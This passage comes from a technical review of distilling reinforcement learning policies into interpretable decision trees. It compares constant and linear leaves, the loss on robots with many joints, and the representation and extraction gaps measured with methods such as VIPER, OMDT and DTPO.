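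If Cichocki used an equivalent version of Inverted Pendulum, 12 constant leaves are enough for a perfect score, so the 223 points that the distilled 32-leaf trees lost came from the extraction rather than the constant leaves.

Linear leaves also do not prevent hardening from reducing a soft tree's return. In Paleja and colleagues' lunar lander experiments, hardening reduced the return of such trees from 289 to −127.

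### When a better fit earns less

Linear leaves can also predict a DQN's Q-values instead of its actions. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) introduced linear model U-trees, which do this. It compared them with several baselines, including M5, an older tree algorithm that can fit either constant or linear leaves.

| Task | DQN teacher | M5, constant leaves | M5, linear leaves |
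|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −126 | −200 | −179 |
| Cart-pole | 176 | 66 | 50 |
| Flappy Bird | 123 | 42 | 78 |

The linear leaves predicted the Q-values more accurately on all three tasks but earned a lower return on cart-pole. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from the teacher's entire training and included many poor early decisions. Their own linear model U-trees gave more weight to recent data and scored about 146 on cart-pole with the same kind of data, so the choice of data therefore mattered more on that task than the type of leaf.

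### Reading a linear leaf

Half-cheetah has 17 state features and 6 torques. A constant leaf holds 6 numbers, while a linear leaf needs 17 weights and a constant for each torque, or 18 × 6 = 108 numbers. A sparse linear leaf is a compromise in which each formula uses only a few features. With e features per formula, a sparse leaf for k actions has k(2e + 1) entries, because the reader needs e feature names, e weights and a constant for each action.

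| Leaf type | Entries per leaf | Entries in 64 leaves | Leaves that fit in 384 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 384 | 64 |
| Linear, 1 feature per torque | 18 | 1,152 | 21 |
| Linear, 2 features per torque | 30 | 1,920 | 12 |
| Linear, all 17 features | 108 | 6,912 | 3 |

A limit on the number of leaves therefore isn't enough to keep a tree with linear leaves readable. An extreme case is the ship-docking tree in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022). It was distilled from a PPO network with 9 inputs and 5 controls, which set the forces and angles of the ship's thrusters. The tree hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network, and each control was off by 8% to 9% of its range on average. The tree had 681 leaves with 50 numbers each, or about 34,000 numbers, roughly a fifth as many as the network's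 166,000 or so weights. The follow-up study, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), says that nobody could simulate the whole tree by hand, though parts of it remain readable.

Linear leaves do offer one kind of explanation that constant leaves lack. Gjærum and colleagues measured how strongly each feature pulled on an action by dividing its term in the formula by the total size of all the terms:

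$$I_f=\frac{w_fx_f}{\sum_j|w_jx_j|}$$

A captain could see, for instance, that the distance to the quay accounts for most of a thruster's force at that moment. This explanation leaves out the tests that led to the leaf, and it treats the force and angle of one thruster as separate decisions.

### Sparse formulas

Paleja and colleagues build sparse leaves by scoring each feature in each leaf and keeping only those with the highest scores. They select the features during training, so the remaining weights can adjust to the removal of the others.

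One of their lunar lander trees, with one feature per formula, contains a leaf for when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0:

```
main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
side engine = 9.8 × angle - 0.5
```

At an angle of 0.1 radians, the outputs are 0.41 and 0.48. The formulas make it easy to see that the side engine responds to tilt almost five times as strongly as the main engine. But unlike a constant leaf, whose output never exceeds the actions it averaged, a formula can give an action outside the engine's range. At 0.5 radians, the second formula gives 4.4, so the simulator has to clip it to the engine's limit of 1.

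On lunar lander, leaf formulas with two or three features gave higher returns than a larger set of constant leaves, with fewer parameters to read. Paleja and colleagues count 157 parameters in their tree with 32 constant leaves, which scored 192. A tree with eight leaves and two features per formula had 101 parameters and scored 258, and a third feature raised these figures to 133 and 276. Formulas with one feature scored only 190. With two features per formula, going from 2 leaves to 32 improved the return only slightly.

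The difference between one feature and two was similar on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. With four leaves and one feature per formula, the policy scored 859 and made 30 unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. With two features per formula, it scored 911 and made none. Each result comes from a single policy, and one with only two leaves and one feature per formula made 14 unsafe changes, so chance probably played a part.

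Sparse leaves also remain easy for a solver to check, because a linear formula takes its largest value at a corner of the leaf's box of states. The solver finds that corner by setting each feature with a positive weight to its upper limit and each feature with a negative weight to its lower limit.

Paleja and colleagues asked 34 participants to calculate the acceleration and lane change that a policy would output. Participants were faster and more accurate with a continuous control tree than with a neural network, and they rated the tree as more interpretable. The study did not test the same tree with constant leaves, so it did not measure how much more effort it takes to read a formula than a single number.

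## Whether the loss grows with the number of action dimensions

A single tree can control the six joints of a half-cheetah or the twelve of a four-legged robot, because a leaf can hold one value per joint. In theory, a readable tree should often lose more return as the number of joints rises. The measurements are harder to interpret, because robots with more joints usually also have more state features, and some can fall over.

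### Sharing leaves among the joints

Suppose each of a robot's m joints pushes forwards when its own state feature is above 0 and backwards otherwise. A single tree for the whole robot needs a leaf for every combination of pushes, or 2^m leaves. If each joint has its own tree, each tree needs one test and two leaves, so the trees have 2m leaves in total. With six joints, the single tree needs 64 leaves and the separate trees need 12, and with twelve joints these totals rise to 4,096 and 24.

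A shared tree that is too small fits some joints well and others poorly. CART adds up the squared errors of all the joints, and in this example each test removes the error of one joint. With eight leaves, every path has three tests, so three of the six joints move correctly. For the other three, the tree outputs the average of a forward and a backward push, which is zero.

Finer control requires even more leaves. If each torque varies in proportion to its own feature, the tree has to divide every feature into bands, as in the earlier pole-balancing example. The table shows how many bands each joint gets in this case when the tree has 64 leaves, and the root-mean-square error as a share of the torque's range.

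| Joints | Bands per joint, shared tree | Error | Bands per joint, separate trees | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.5% | 64 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6% | 32 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2% | 21 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 14.4% | 10 | 2.9% |

But a shared tree needs fewer leaves than separate trees if all the joints depend on the same feature. When six torques all depend on the phase of the robot's stride, a shared tree with 64 leaves can divide the stride into 64 phases and store six torques for each. Separate trees would need 64 leaves each, or 384 in total, to do the same. Extra joints therefore make a shared tree larger only if their torques change at different places in the state space.

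### From torque errors to lost return

If the teacher's action is the best one in a state, its action value is at a peak there. Near a smooth peak, the value falls with the square of the distance. Let δᵢ be the error in joint i and k the steepness of the fall, which we assume is the same for every joint. If all the errors have the same size e, the value lost in one step is

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\approx\frac{k}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i^2=\frac{k}{2}\,m\,e^2$$

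If each joint has the same error, the loss with six joints is six times the loss with one. In the shared tree above, going from one joint to six also makes each error 32 times as large, so the loss per step rises by a factor of 6 × 32², or about 6,000. With separate trees, the factor is about 200.

The formula holds only if errors in different joints don't interact, but on a robot they often do. If the value depends only on the sum of the torques, six equal errors in the same direction cause 36 times as much loss as one error, while three positive and three negative errors of the same size cancel and cause no loss. The formula also doesn't apply near a fall, where a slightly larger error can end the episode.

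### Why state features could matter more

The number of state features, d, can have a much larger effect than the number of joints. If the teacher's action depends on every feature and the tree has to cover the whole state space, halving the error requires bands half as wide for each feature, and therefore 2^d times as many leaves. That factor is 256 for Swimmer's 8 features, 2,048 for Hopper's 11 and 131,072 for half-cheetah's 17.

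A running robot visits only a small part of this space. The phase of its stride nearly determines all of its features, so the visited states lie close to a loop, which the tree has to cut into segments. Halving the error takes only about twice as many leaves, however many features there are. The tree needs more than one feature to locate a state on the loop, because a joint angle passes through most values twice per stride, once in each direction.

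Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use the same idea to collect training data for trees with oblique tests and linear leaves. They point out that sampling states at random scales poorly with dimension, so they instead run the teacher, cluster the visited states and add a little noise to the cluster centres. The resulting data cover the teacher's usual path and the states near it.

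The states around the loop matter because a student's own errors push it off the loop. The number of features then matters again, because the student needs corrections that depend on how far each part of the body is out of place. A robot that can't fall may drift back to its usual stride without precise corrections, but one that balances on one or two legs may need them.

### Results on simulated robots

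The table collects results for trees with constant leaves on MuJoCo robots. Random policies earn very little return on these tasks compared with the teachers, so the last column is close to the normalised return gap.

| Robot | State features | Action dimension | Study | Leaves | Teacher | Tree | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 355 | 355 | 0% |
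| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | Kohler and colleagues, 2024 | about 32 | – | – | matched teacher |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | Kohler and colleagues, 2024 | about 32 | – | – | failed |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | Bastani and colleagues | 4,879 | 4,189 | 4,014 | 4% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 8,898 | 5,023 | 44% |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 | Kohler and colleagues, 2024 | about 32 | – | – | matched teacher |
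| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 3,917 | 1,815 | 54% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | Kohler and colleagues, 2024 | about 32 | – | – | failed |

Ringer and Tokic's results seem to show a clear increase. Their trees lost about 10% or less of the return on the continuous tasks with one or two action dimensions, and about half on the two robots with six. But the robots also have more state features, 17 compared with 2 to 8 for the other tasks, so the results can't separate the effect of action dimensions from that of state features. None of the tasks has three, four or five action dimensions.

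The 2024 results with INTERPRETER are evidence against the loss growing with the number of action dimensions. Its small trees matched the teacher on HalfCheetah, which has six action dimensions, but failed on Hopper, which has three.

### Three answers for half-cheetah

The same robot gave losses of 4%, 44% and roughly nothing, so the number of joints can't explain the differences.

The difference in the teachers' skill accounts for much of the contrast between the two measured gaps. Bastani and colleagues copied a PPO network that scored 4,189, less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's teacher. Ringer and Tokic's tree lost 3,875 points but still scored about 1,000 more than Bastani and colleagues' tree, with about a fifth as many leaves. If the two versions of the task are comparable, Ringer and Tokic's tree was the better policy despite its larger loss. A faster gait may also be harder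 to copy because it needs more precise timing, though neither study tested this. Bastani and colleagues' tree is also 76 times the size treated as readable here, so its 4% loss is weak evidence about trees that a person could read.

The teacher is a less likely explanation for the difference between Ringer and Tokic's result and INTERPRETER's, because both studies used networks trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, from the same software library. INTERPRETER's difference tests may suit a gait in which joints move relative to each other, and its training data include states the student reaches. Ringer and Tokic cite INTERPRETER as their distillation method, but they describe fitting a tree to states and actions generated by the teacher, and mention neither difference tests nor states the student reaches. If they used neither, their tree would have had coarser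 boundaries and no training on recovering from its own mistakes.

The word "matched" also calls for some caution, because Kohler and colleagues reported no exact returns for these robots. In their larger 2025 comparison, students on the MuJoCo robots scored well below their teachers on average, even with DAgger, though that average includes linear policies and small networks as well as trees. Some fairly simple policies solved half-cheetah in the 2025 study, but the threshold for solving it was 3,000 points, a third of what Ringer and Tokic's teacher earned. A policy could therefore solve the task and still have a normalised gap of about two thirds.

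### Robots that fall

In Hopper and Walker2d, episodes end when the robot falls. They don't in Swimmer and half-cheetah, and this difference matters more than the number of joints. A half-cheetah that stumbles loses some speed and carries on, whereas a Walker2d robot that falls loses all the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, including one point per step for staying upright.

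A rough calculation shows how much return a tree can lose when a fall ends the episode. Walker2d episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the teacher earned about 3.9 points per step. Suppose a tree walks as well as the teacher but has a fixed 1 in 550 chance of falling at each step. Its average episode would last 461 steps and its average return would be about 1,805, almost the same as the 1,815 that Ringer and Tokic measured. If a half-cheetah tree made serious mistakes at the same rate, but each one only set it back by 20 steps, it would lose about 4% of its return.

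The spread in returns also suggests that falls contribute to the Walker2d tree's loss. The spread was 1,061 points for that tree, or 58% of its mean return, but only 356 points, or 7%, for the half-cheetah tree. The calculation above predicts a larger spread for Walker2d, about 1,330 points, so some of the loss may come from slower walking, but falls could account for most of it.

The average return can also reach the pass mark when the robot falls. Ringer and Tokic counted Walker2d as solved at 1,500 points because they took that score to imply steady walking. But at the teacher's pace, a robot passes 1,500 after about 380 steps, even if it then falls. Kohler and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 2,000, which the tree that passed at 1,500 would have missed.

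None of these comparisons isolates the effect of action dimension, because none varies the number of joints while keeping the state features and the rules for ending an episode the same. Distillation failed on hopper, which has three joints, but succeeded on half-cheetah, which has six. This suggests that a robot's stability can affect the loss more than its number of joints does.

### One tree or one tree per joint

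In the bachelor's thesis *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, Polenciuc (2025) compared a single tree shared by all joints with separate trees for each joint. The trees learned from recorded D4RL data instead of a teacher, so the results do not measure the return lost in distillation. Each tree received the current state, the time step and a target for the remaining return. Scores are scaled so that a low reference return is 0 and a high one is 100, and the table averages them over nine datasets from Hopper, half-cheetah and Walker2d.

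| Size limit | Shared tree | One tree per joint |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 3 or 8 leaves | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Depth 5 or 32 leaves | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| Depth 20 and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 | 38.1 |
| Depth 30, any number of leaves | 63.6 | – |

The limits appear to apply to each tree, so the separate trees could have three times as many leaves in total on Hopper and six times as many on the other robots. Even so, they had no advantage at the two smaller sizes. They should have done far better if each joint switched according to its own feature. Perhaps the main movements of all the joints depend on the same few features, or coarse approximations made separately for each joint work badly together. The separate trees did better at the largest size where both designs were tested, but a policy of six trees with 1,024 leaves each is far too large to read.

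As a second check, the next table shows each robot's best results, averaged over three datasets, and adds an ensemble of 1,000 small trees as a benchmark.

| Robot | Joints | Shared tree, no leaf limit | One tree per joint, up to 1,024 leaves | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 84 | 52 | 87 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 42 | 36 | 57 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 64 | 27 | 86 |

The shared tree fell 3% short of the ensemble on Hopper, which has three joints, and about 25% short on half-cheetah and Walker2d, which have six each. This is consistent with a loss that grows with the number of action dimensions, although the robots with six joints also have six more state features than Hopper. The separate trees don't follow the same pattern. They fell slightly further short on Hopper (41%) than on half-cheetah (37%), and furthest short on Walker2d (69%).

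These scores also overstate the trees' performance, because Polenciuc tried about 20 target returns for every training seed and kept the highest score. The trees' scores changed erratically with the target. On one Hopper dataset, lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut a tree's score from 114 to 59.

### Trees that have to cooperate

Separate trees can each copy the teacher well and still perform badly together. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in teams of agents, where each agent has its own tree, much as each joint does in the thesis. The paper compares two ways of training these trees, both based on VIPER.

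The simpler method, IVIPER, trains one agent's tree at a time while neural teachers control the others, so each tree learns only from states reached with those teachers. When trees control all the agents, the team reaches states that no tree trained on.

MAVIPER collects its data with all the trees acting together and grows them in parallel, one level at a time. Before adding a level to one agent's tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do in each training state. If too few of them would choose the right action, it drops that state, because one agent's correct action helps little when the rest of the team acts wrongly. It also changes VIPER's weights to average over the other agents' possible actions.

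Replacing a single agent's network with a MAVIPER tree of depth 6 (at most 64 leaves) kept at least 75% of the team's performance in every environment. The difference between MAVIPER and IVIPER was larger when whole teams used trees. In one game, two defenders must cover two targets to stop an adversary from finding out which one is real. Against a range of opponents, defenders with trees of depth 4 succeeded 77% of the time with MAVIPER and 33% with IVIPER. The MAVIPER defenders usually split the targets between them, and each defender's tree mainly tested the defender's position relative to one target. Both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target and left the other uncovered.

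A similar mismatch could affect a leg if the hip tree and the knee tree are each trained as though the other joint will move exactly as the teacher would move it. The comparison is limited because the agents in these games had their own observations and chose from a few discrete actions, while a robot's joints share one state and one body. The teams also had only two or three agents, and Milani and colleagues did not test whether the loss grows with team size. The RGMDT upper bound on a team's loss grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the actual loss may not.

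### A regression on task attributes

The random forest that Kohler and colleagues trained for their 2025 benchmark seems to answer the question directly. The action dimension had an importance of only 1.4 out of 100 for the time needed to compute an action, compared with 80.9 for the number of state features. Its importance for code size was 2.0.

But the forest predicts complexity, not lost return. A task whose trees are all small and all fail would count as simple.

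The study's list of tasks also mixes two measures, the number of choices for discrete actions and the number of outputs for continuous ones. If the forest used these values, Seaquest counted as 18 and half-cheetah as only 6. Lunar lander counted as 4 in its discrete version and 2 in its continuous version, even though the continuous policy has more to control. An importance of 1.4 for such a mixed attribute is very weak evidence about the effect of adding joints. Only eight of the 16 tasks have continuous actions, with between 1 and 6 outputs each.

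### A quadruped with twelve joints

MuJoCo also includes robots with more joints, such as Ant with 8 torques and Humanoid with 17. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, worked with a simulation of the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with a hip, thigh and calf joint on each leg, or twelve joints in all. They trained PPO teachers to walk, trot, pace and bound, then distilled each one into three kinds of student:

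- Gradient boosting machines add up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
- Explainable boosting machines add up lookup tables, each of which depends on one or two features.
- Symbolic policies are short formulas found by an evolutionary search.

Controlling the robot on their own, the boosted trees earned over 10% more return than the teacher when walking, about 3% more when trotting, 2% more when pacing and nearly 7% more when bounding. The lookup tables did about as well as the boosted trees at trotting, pacing and bounding. The symbolic policies could not keep the robot going for more than a couple of strides.

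Tree ensembles can therefore copy a twelve-joint policy well, but a reader can't follow one path to a decision because every tree in the ensemble contributes to the output. The lookup tables also worked well, which suggests that the teacher's joint commands were close to sums of simple functions. A single tree represents such sums inefficiently. If a command is the sum of five functions, each with four levels, the lookup tables need 20 entries, while a single tree may need 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves.

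Several aspects of the set-up made the task easier. The policy set target positions for the joints 50 times a second, and a simple controller turned these targets into torques, which reduces the effect of small errors. The inputs also included the current stage of the gait, the time spent in that stage and the previous joint commands. These inputs were often among the most important for the boosted trees, which is consistent with the joints following a common rhythm.

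Acero and Li also changed how DAgger collects training data. They alternated the student's actions with the teacher's, instead of letting the student control whole episodes from the start, and gradually reduced the teacher's share to one step in eight. This change stabilized the students' gaits, which were unstable without it, and 10 minutes of simulated movement per gait were then enough to train a student, compared with 205 hours for each teacher.

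### Keeping the joints out of the tree

A designer can also avoid the problem by letting the tree choose a movement and leaving the joints to a network. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SkillTree*, did this for simulated robot arms that complete several subtasks in a row, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The method works as follows:

1. Cut recorded movements into segments of ten steps, and train a network to represent each segment by one of 8 or 16 skills.
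2. Train a second network, the decoder, to turn the chosen skill and the current state into joint commands.
3. Train a soft tree by reinforcement learning to choose a new skill every ten steps.
4. Run the soft tree to collect data, and use CART to fit an ordinary tree of depth 6 to its choices.

The ordinary tree has up to 64 leaves, and each leaf holds a single skill number, however many joints the arm has. The tree also makes a tenth as many decisions as a policy that acts at every step.

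For comparison, Wen and colleagues used CART to imitate SPiRL, a neural method that also uses skills but represents them as continuous values. The table shows the average number of subtasks completed. The kitchen tasks have 60 state features and 9 action dimensions, and the office task has 97 state features and 8 action dimensions.

| Task | SPiRL network | CART copy of SPiRL, about 1,000 leaves | SkillTree after distillation, 64 leaves |
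|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set of subtasks | 3.08 | 2.11 | 3.06 |
| Kitchen, second set of subtasks | 2.82 | 1.16 | 2.52 |
| CALVIN (drawer, slider and lights) | 2.80 | 1.02 | 2.42 |
| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The CART copies lost between 31% and 100% of their teacher's score, although they had about 15 times as many leaves as SkillTree. They were trained only on the teacher's episodes, so part of this loss may come from the copying method. SkillTree's final step, which turns a soft tree into an ordinary one, lost almost nothing. On the first kitchen task, the soft tree completed 2.90 subtasks and the ordinary tree 3.06. When Wen and colleagues removed the less successful episodes from the training data, the ordinary tree completed 3.25, and one of depth 3 completed 3.03.

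These scores measure the tree and the decoder together. The tree shows when the policy switches skills, but each skill is only a number. Someone has to watch the arm to learn what a skill does, and a single skill can contribute to several subtasks. A solver could prove which skill the tree selects in a given region of states, but to prove that the arm won't hit anything, it would have to analyse the decoder, the network that produces the movements.

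## How much of the loss comes from the tree and how much from the copying

Splitting a return gap into the representation gap, which is due to the tree's size, and the extraction gap, which is due to the copying, requires the best tree of the student's size. That tree is hard to find because a tree's action in one state affects which states come later, so a method that picks one test at a time isn't guaranteed to find it. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) proved in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* that finding the best tree of a given shape is NP-hard, so every known exact method can need exponentially more time as the problem grows.

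They also give an example of a representation gap. A robot must leave a small maze in which one move in ten slips into a neighbouring cell. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, but only a tree of depth 4 or more can represent it. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, because it avoids a staircase-shaped passage that would need many tests and follows a slightly longer route. If a distilled tree of depth 2 took 15 steps, 0.5 of the 2.2 extra steps would come from the tree's size and 1.7 from the copying.

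### A teacher that a one-test tree cannot copy

The opposite can also happen, with a tree that is large enough and a copy that fails. Kohler and colleagues describe such a case in their 2026 paper. The task is a grid of four cells. The agent starts in a random cell, earns 1 for every step it takes in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and stays in the goal once it gets there. These are the best actions:

| | Left column (x ≤ 1) | Right column (x > 1) |
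|---|---|---|
| Top row | right or down | down |
| Bottom row | right | goal, any action |

A tree with a single test can take an optimal action in every cell by going right when x is at most 1 and down otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, its average return is 99.0, the highest any policy can achieve.

The teacher is a table of action values learned with Q-learning. In the goal, all four actions are worth the same, so the teacher's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program picks the first action in its list, the teacher usually goes left in the goal. This doesn't reduce the teacher's return, but it means the teacher uses three actions. A tree with one test has only two leaves, so it can't copy all three.

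The copy has to leave out one of the three actions. Leaving out "left" is harmless. If it leaves out "down", the tree goes right in the left column and left in the right column, so an agent that starts in the top row moves back and forth forever. The average return then drops to 49.75, the same as for a tree with no tests that always goes right. The representation gap is 0 and the extraction gap is about 49.

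Plain imitation favours the bad tree because an agent that reaches the goal stays there, so the goal soon dominates the training data. Kohler and colleagues found that VIPER almost always produced an optimal tree when the teacher broke ties at random, but that VIPER, like DAgger, did so less often when the teacher broke ties by index. VIPER's weights should stop the goal from dominating, since the goal's weight is 0 when the action values are exact, but Q-learning's estimates were probably not exact, which would leave the goal with some weight.

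Larger tasks have the same problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues report cases where the optimal policy computed by Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic models, doesn't fit into a tree of depth 5, although another optimal policy fits into one of depth 2. A method that copies one given teacher can't switch to an equally good teacher that is easier to copy.

### Solving for the best tree when the model is known

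If a researcher knows every transition probability and reward, a solver can search for the best tree directly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* introduced a method for this called OMDT. It starts from a standard way of computing an optimal policy, which chooses how often the agent takes each action in each state:

$$\max_x\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}R(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x_{s,a}=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

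Here x is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and p₀ is the probability of starting in s. The constraint balances departures from each state against starts and arrivals there.

OMDT adds yes-or-no variables that pick a feature and a threshold for every test and an action for every leaf. These variables determine which leaf each state reaches, and constraints set x to 0 for every action except that leaf's. The solver maximises the return over all trees of the chosen depth. As it runs, it improves the best tree found so far and lowers an upper bound on the return of any such tree. Once the best tree's return is within 0.01% of the bound, the solver has proved that the tree is optimal.

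The experiments covered 13 small tasks with trees of depth 3, which have at most eight leaves. VIPER copied an exactly optimal teacher, so none of its losses come from a weak teacher. The table shows the two gaps, calculated from the published scores, as percentages of the teacher's advantage over random play. The solver had two hours, and where it ran out of time, only limits on the gaps are available.

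| Task | States | VIPER's return | OMDT's return | Representation gap | VIPER's extraction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation, blackjack, inventory | 101–533 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 98% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| XOR | 200 | 34% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| Frozen Lake, 4 by 4 | 16 | 67% | 96% | 4% | 29% |
| Frozen Lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 83% | 95% | 5% | 12% |
| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 19% | 68% | at most 32% | at least 49% |
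| Computer network 1 | 256 | 88% | 92% | at most 8% | at least 4% |
| Computer network 2 | 256 | 59% | 58% | at most 41% | unknown |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 128 | 57% | 70% | at most 30% | at least 13% |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 80% | 43% | at most 20% | unknown |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −10% | 52% | at most 48% | at least 62% |

On the seven tasks where the solver proved its tree optimal, the representation gap averages about 1% and the extraction gap about 16%. This sample is biased towards tasks that suit small trees. A tree that matches the unrestricted optimum must be optimal, because no policy can do better, so the solver finishes more easily on tasks where a small tree loses nothing. The six unfinished tasks may well have larger representation gaps.

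The extraction gaps also have different causes. On Frozen Lake, where the agent slips as it crosses a grid with holes, VIPER used leaves on cells its own tree never reaches, so the loss comes from copying the teacher. In XOR, the agent starts at a random point on a plane and earns 1 or −1 depending on whether its action matches a checkerboard-like pattern. An eight-leaf tree reproduces the optimal policy, so perfect imitation would have earned the full return. VIPER failed because CART chooses splits greedily, and on such a pattern no first split looks useful. A better tree-fitting algorithm would close that gap without changing the imitation target.

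### Larger models

Xiong and colleagues' SPOT and the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, dtPAYNT, both try to get past OMDT's limits. DtPAYNT works with whole families of trees:

1. Find the best policy that takes, in each state, an action that some tree in the family would take there. Ignore for now whether a single tree can do all of this.
2. If that policy is no better than the best tree so far, discard the family.
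3. Otherwise, ask a solver whether one tree in the family reproduces the policy. If so, keep that tree as the new best.
4. If not, split the family at a test or leaf that causes the conflict, and repeat with each part.

dtPAYNT was far faster than OMDT across 21 models and depths up to 8. It can also shrink a tree made by another program. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the optimal performance. For another protocol, a tree with 10 tests kept 93% of the optimum and was about 38 times smaller than a tree that copied an optimal policy. These trees may take a random action when a leaf prescribes an unavailable one, which saves tests but makes the policy slightly harder to read.

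SPOT alternates between evaluating the current tree and solving for the tree that looks best under that evaluation. On a model of the FireWire protocol with 4,093 states, OMDT reached a normalised return of 0.05 after an hour. SPOT reached 0.64 when it started from a five-minute OMDT solution, but about −0.01 when it started from a random policy. Its proof of convergence applies only if a tree of the permitted size can represent an optimal policy, meaning there is no representation gap. Otherwise, SPOT's trees give only an upper limit on the size of the gap. Xiong and colleagues didn't run VIPER, so their results don't show how much a copied tree would have lost.

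### Exhaustive search with a simulator

OMDT can't list the states of Cart-pole and Pendulum because they are continuous. *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, describes a search that needs only a deterministic simulator. The search tries every tree whose thresholds come from a fixed grid, runs each one from the given starting states and keeps the best.

The number of candidates is enormous. With p possible tests, n tests in the tree and k actions, it is

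$$p^{\,n}\,k^{\,n+1}$$

For cart-pole with five thresholds per feature (p = 20), there are about 3 × 10¹¹ possible full trees of depth 3. The program reduces the number it has to evaluate by recording which states reach each test. Suppose a test checks whether the angle is at least 1, and the smallest angle that passed during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would change nothing, so the program skips to the next threshold above 2.3.

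This pruning cut the cart-pole search from 2.2 million trees to 49,000, and from 3.1 seconds to 0.2, for trees of depth 2 and one starting state. At depth 3, the average time ranged from 10 seconds to 24 minutes, depending on the grid of thresholds. A finer grid sometimes made the search faster because it contained a tree that balanced the pole for the full 10,000 steps, and the program could stop once it found that tree. The usual limit is 500 steps, so this result is much stronger evidence that small trees can balance the pole, at least from the tested starting states.

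Demirović and colleagues left out comparisons with VIPER and other methods because those methods make different assumptions. They also measured the number of steps instead of the usual reward. Their work therefore doesn't give an extraction gap. The approach also can't scale to the largest trees a person could read, because a full tree of depth 6 has 63 tests, which gives about 10¹⁰¹ candidates on the same grid.

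### Training the tree on reward

Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), which Vos and Verwer proposed in 2024, does not guarantee an optimal tree but needs only ordinary experience from a simulator. It starts with a single leaf that chooses every action with equal probability. In each round it collects 10,000 steps and works out which actions led to more reward than expected. It raises the target probability of those actions in the states where the agent took them and lowers it for the others. CART then fits a new tree to these targets. If "right" has worked well at positive pole angles and badly at negative ones, its targets might be 0.6 and 0.4, and CART will place a threshold near an angle of 0. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

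With trees of at most 16 leaves, VIPER, which copied the DQN, had the higher average return on 10 of 17 tasks, and DTPO had the higher return on the other 7. The table shows eight of the 17 tasks, with returns averaged over three training runs.

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −87 | −85 | −66 | −79 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two torques | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
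| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 3D navigation | 0.00 | 49.3 | 0.00 | 53.2 |
| Computer network, tree-shaped | 4,843 | 5,412 | 4,840 | 5,506 |

On 3D navigation, the DQN and the tree copied from it both scored 0, so the return gap is 0. But another tree of the same size scored 49.3. The best tree of that size therefore beats both the teacher and the student by at least 49.3, so the extraction gap is at least 49.3 and the representation gap is at most −49.3, and the two cancel. A return gap of zero can thus mean either that the student performs very well or that it copied a teacher that performs badly.

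The better of the two trees still trailed the better network on several tasks, by about 20 points on acrobot, 58 on Pendulum, 155 on swing-up and 0.12 on tic-tac-toe. These differences are upper limits on the loss from using a tree, since neither method proves that its tree is the best possible. On tic-tac-toe, VIPER lost 0.31 compared with its teacher, and at least 0.19 of that came from the copying.

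DTPO's results also vary from run to run. On swing-up, its average with 16 leaves was slightly below VIPER's, but in a separate experiment that kept the best of six runs, DTPO did better than VIPER at every size from 16 to 128 leaves. On Pendulum, VIPER did better with 8 and 16 leaves, and the two were about equal with 128.

### Learning which tests to make

One alternative to training a tree is to train an agent to ask the questions that make up a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) makes this possible for any task with states, actions and rewards, formally called a Markov decision process (MDP). It expands the task by adding a set of questions the agent can ask, along with a lower and an upper bound for every feature, which record what the agent has found out so far.

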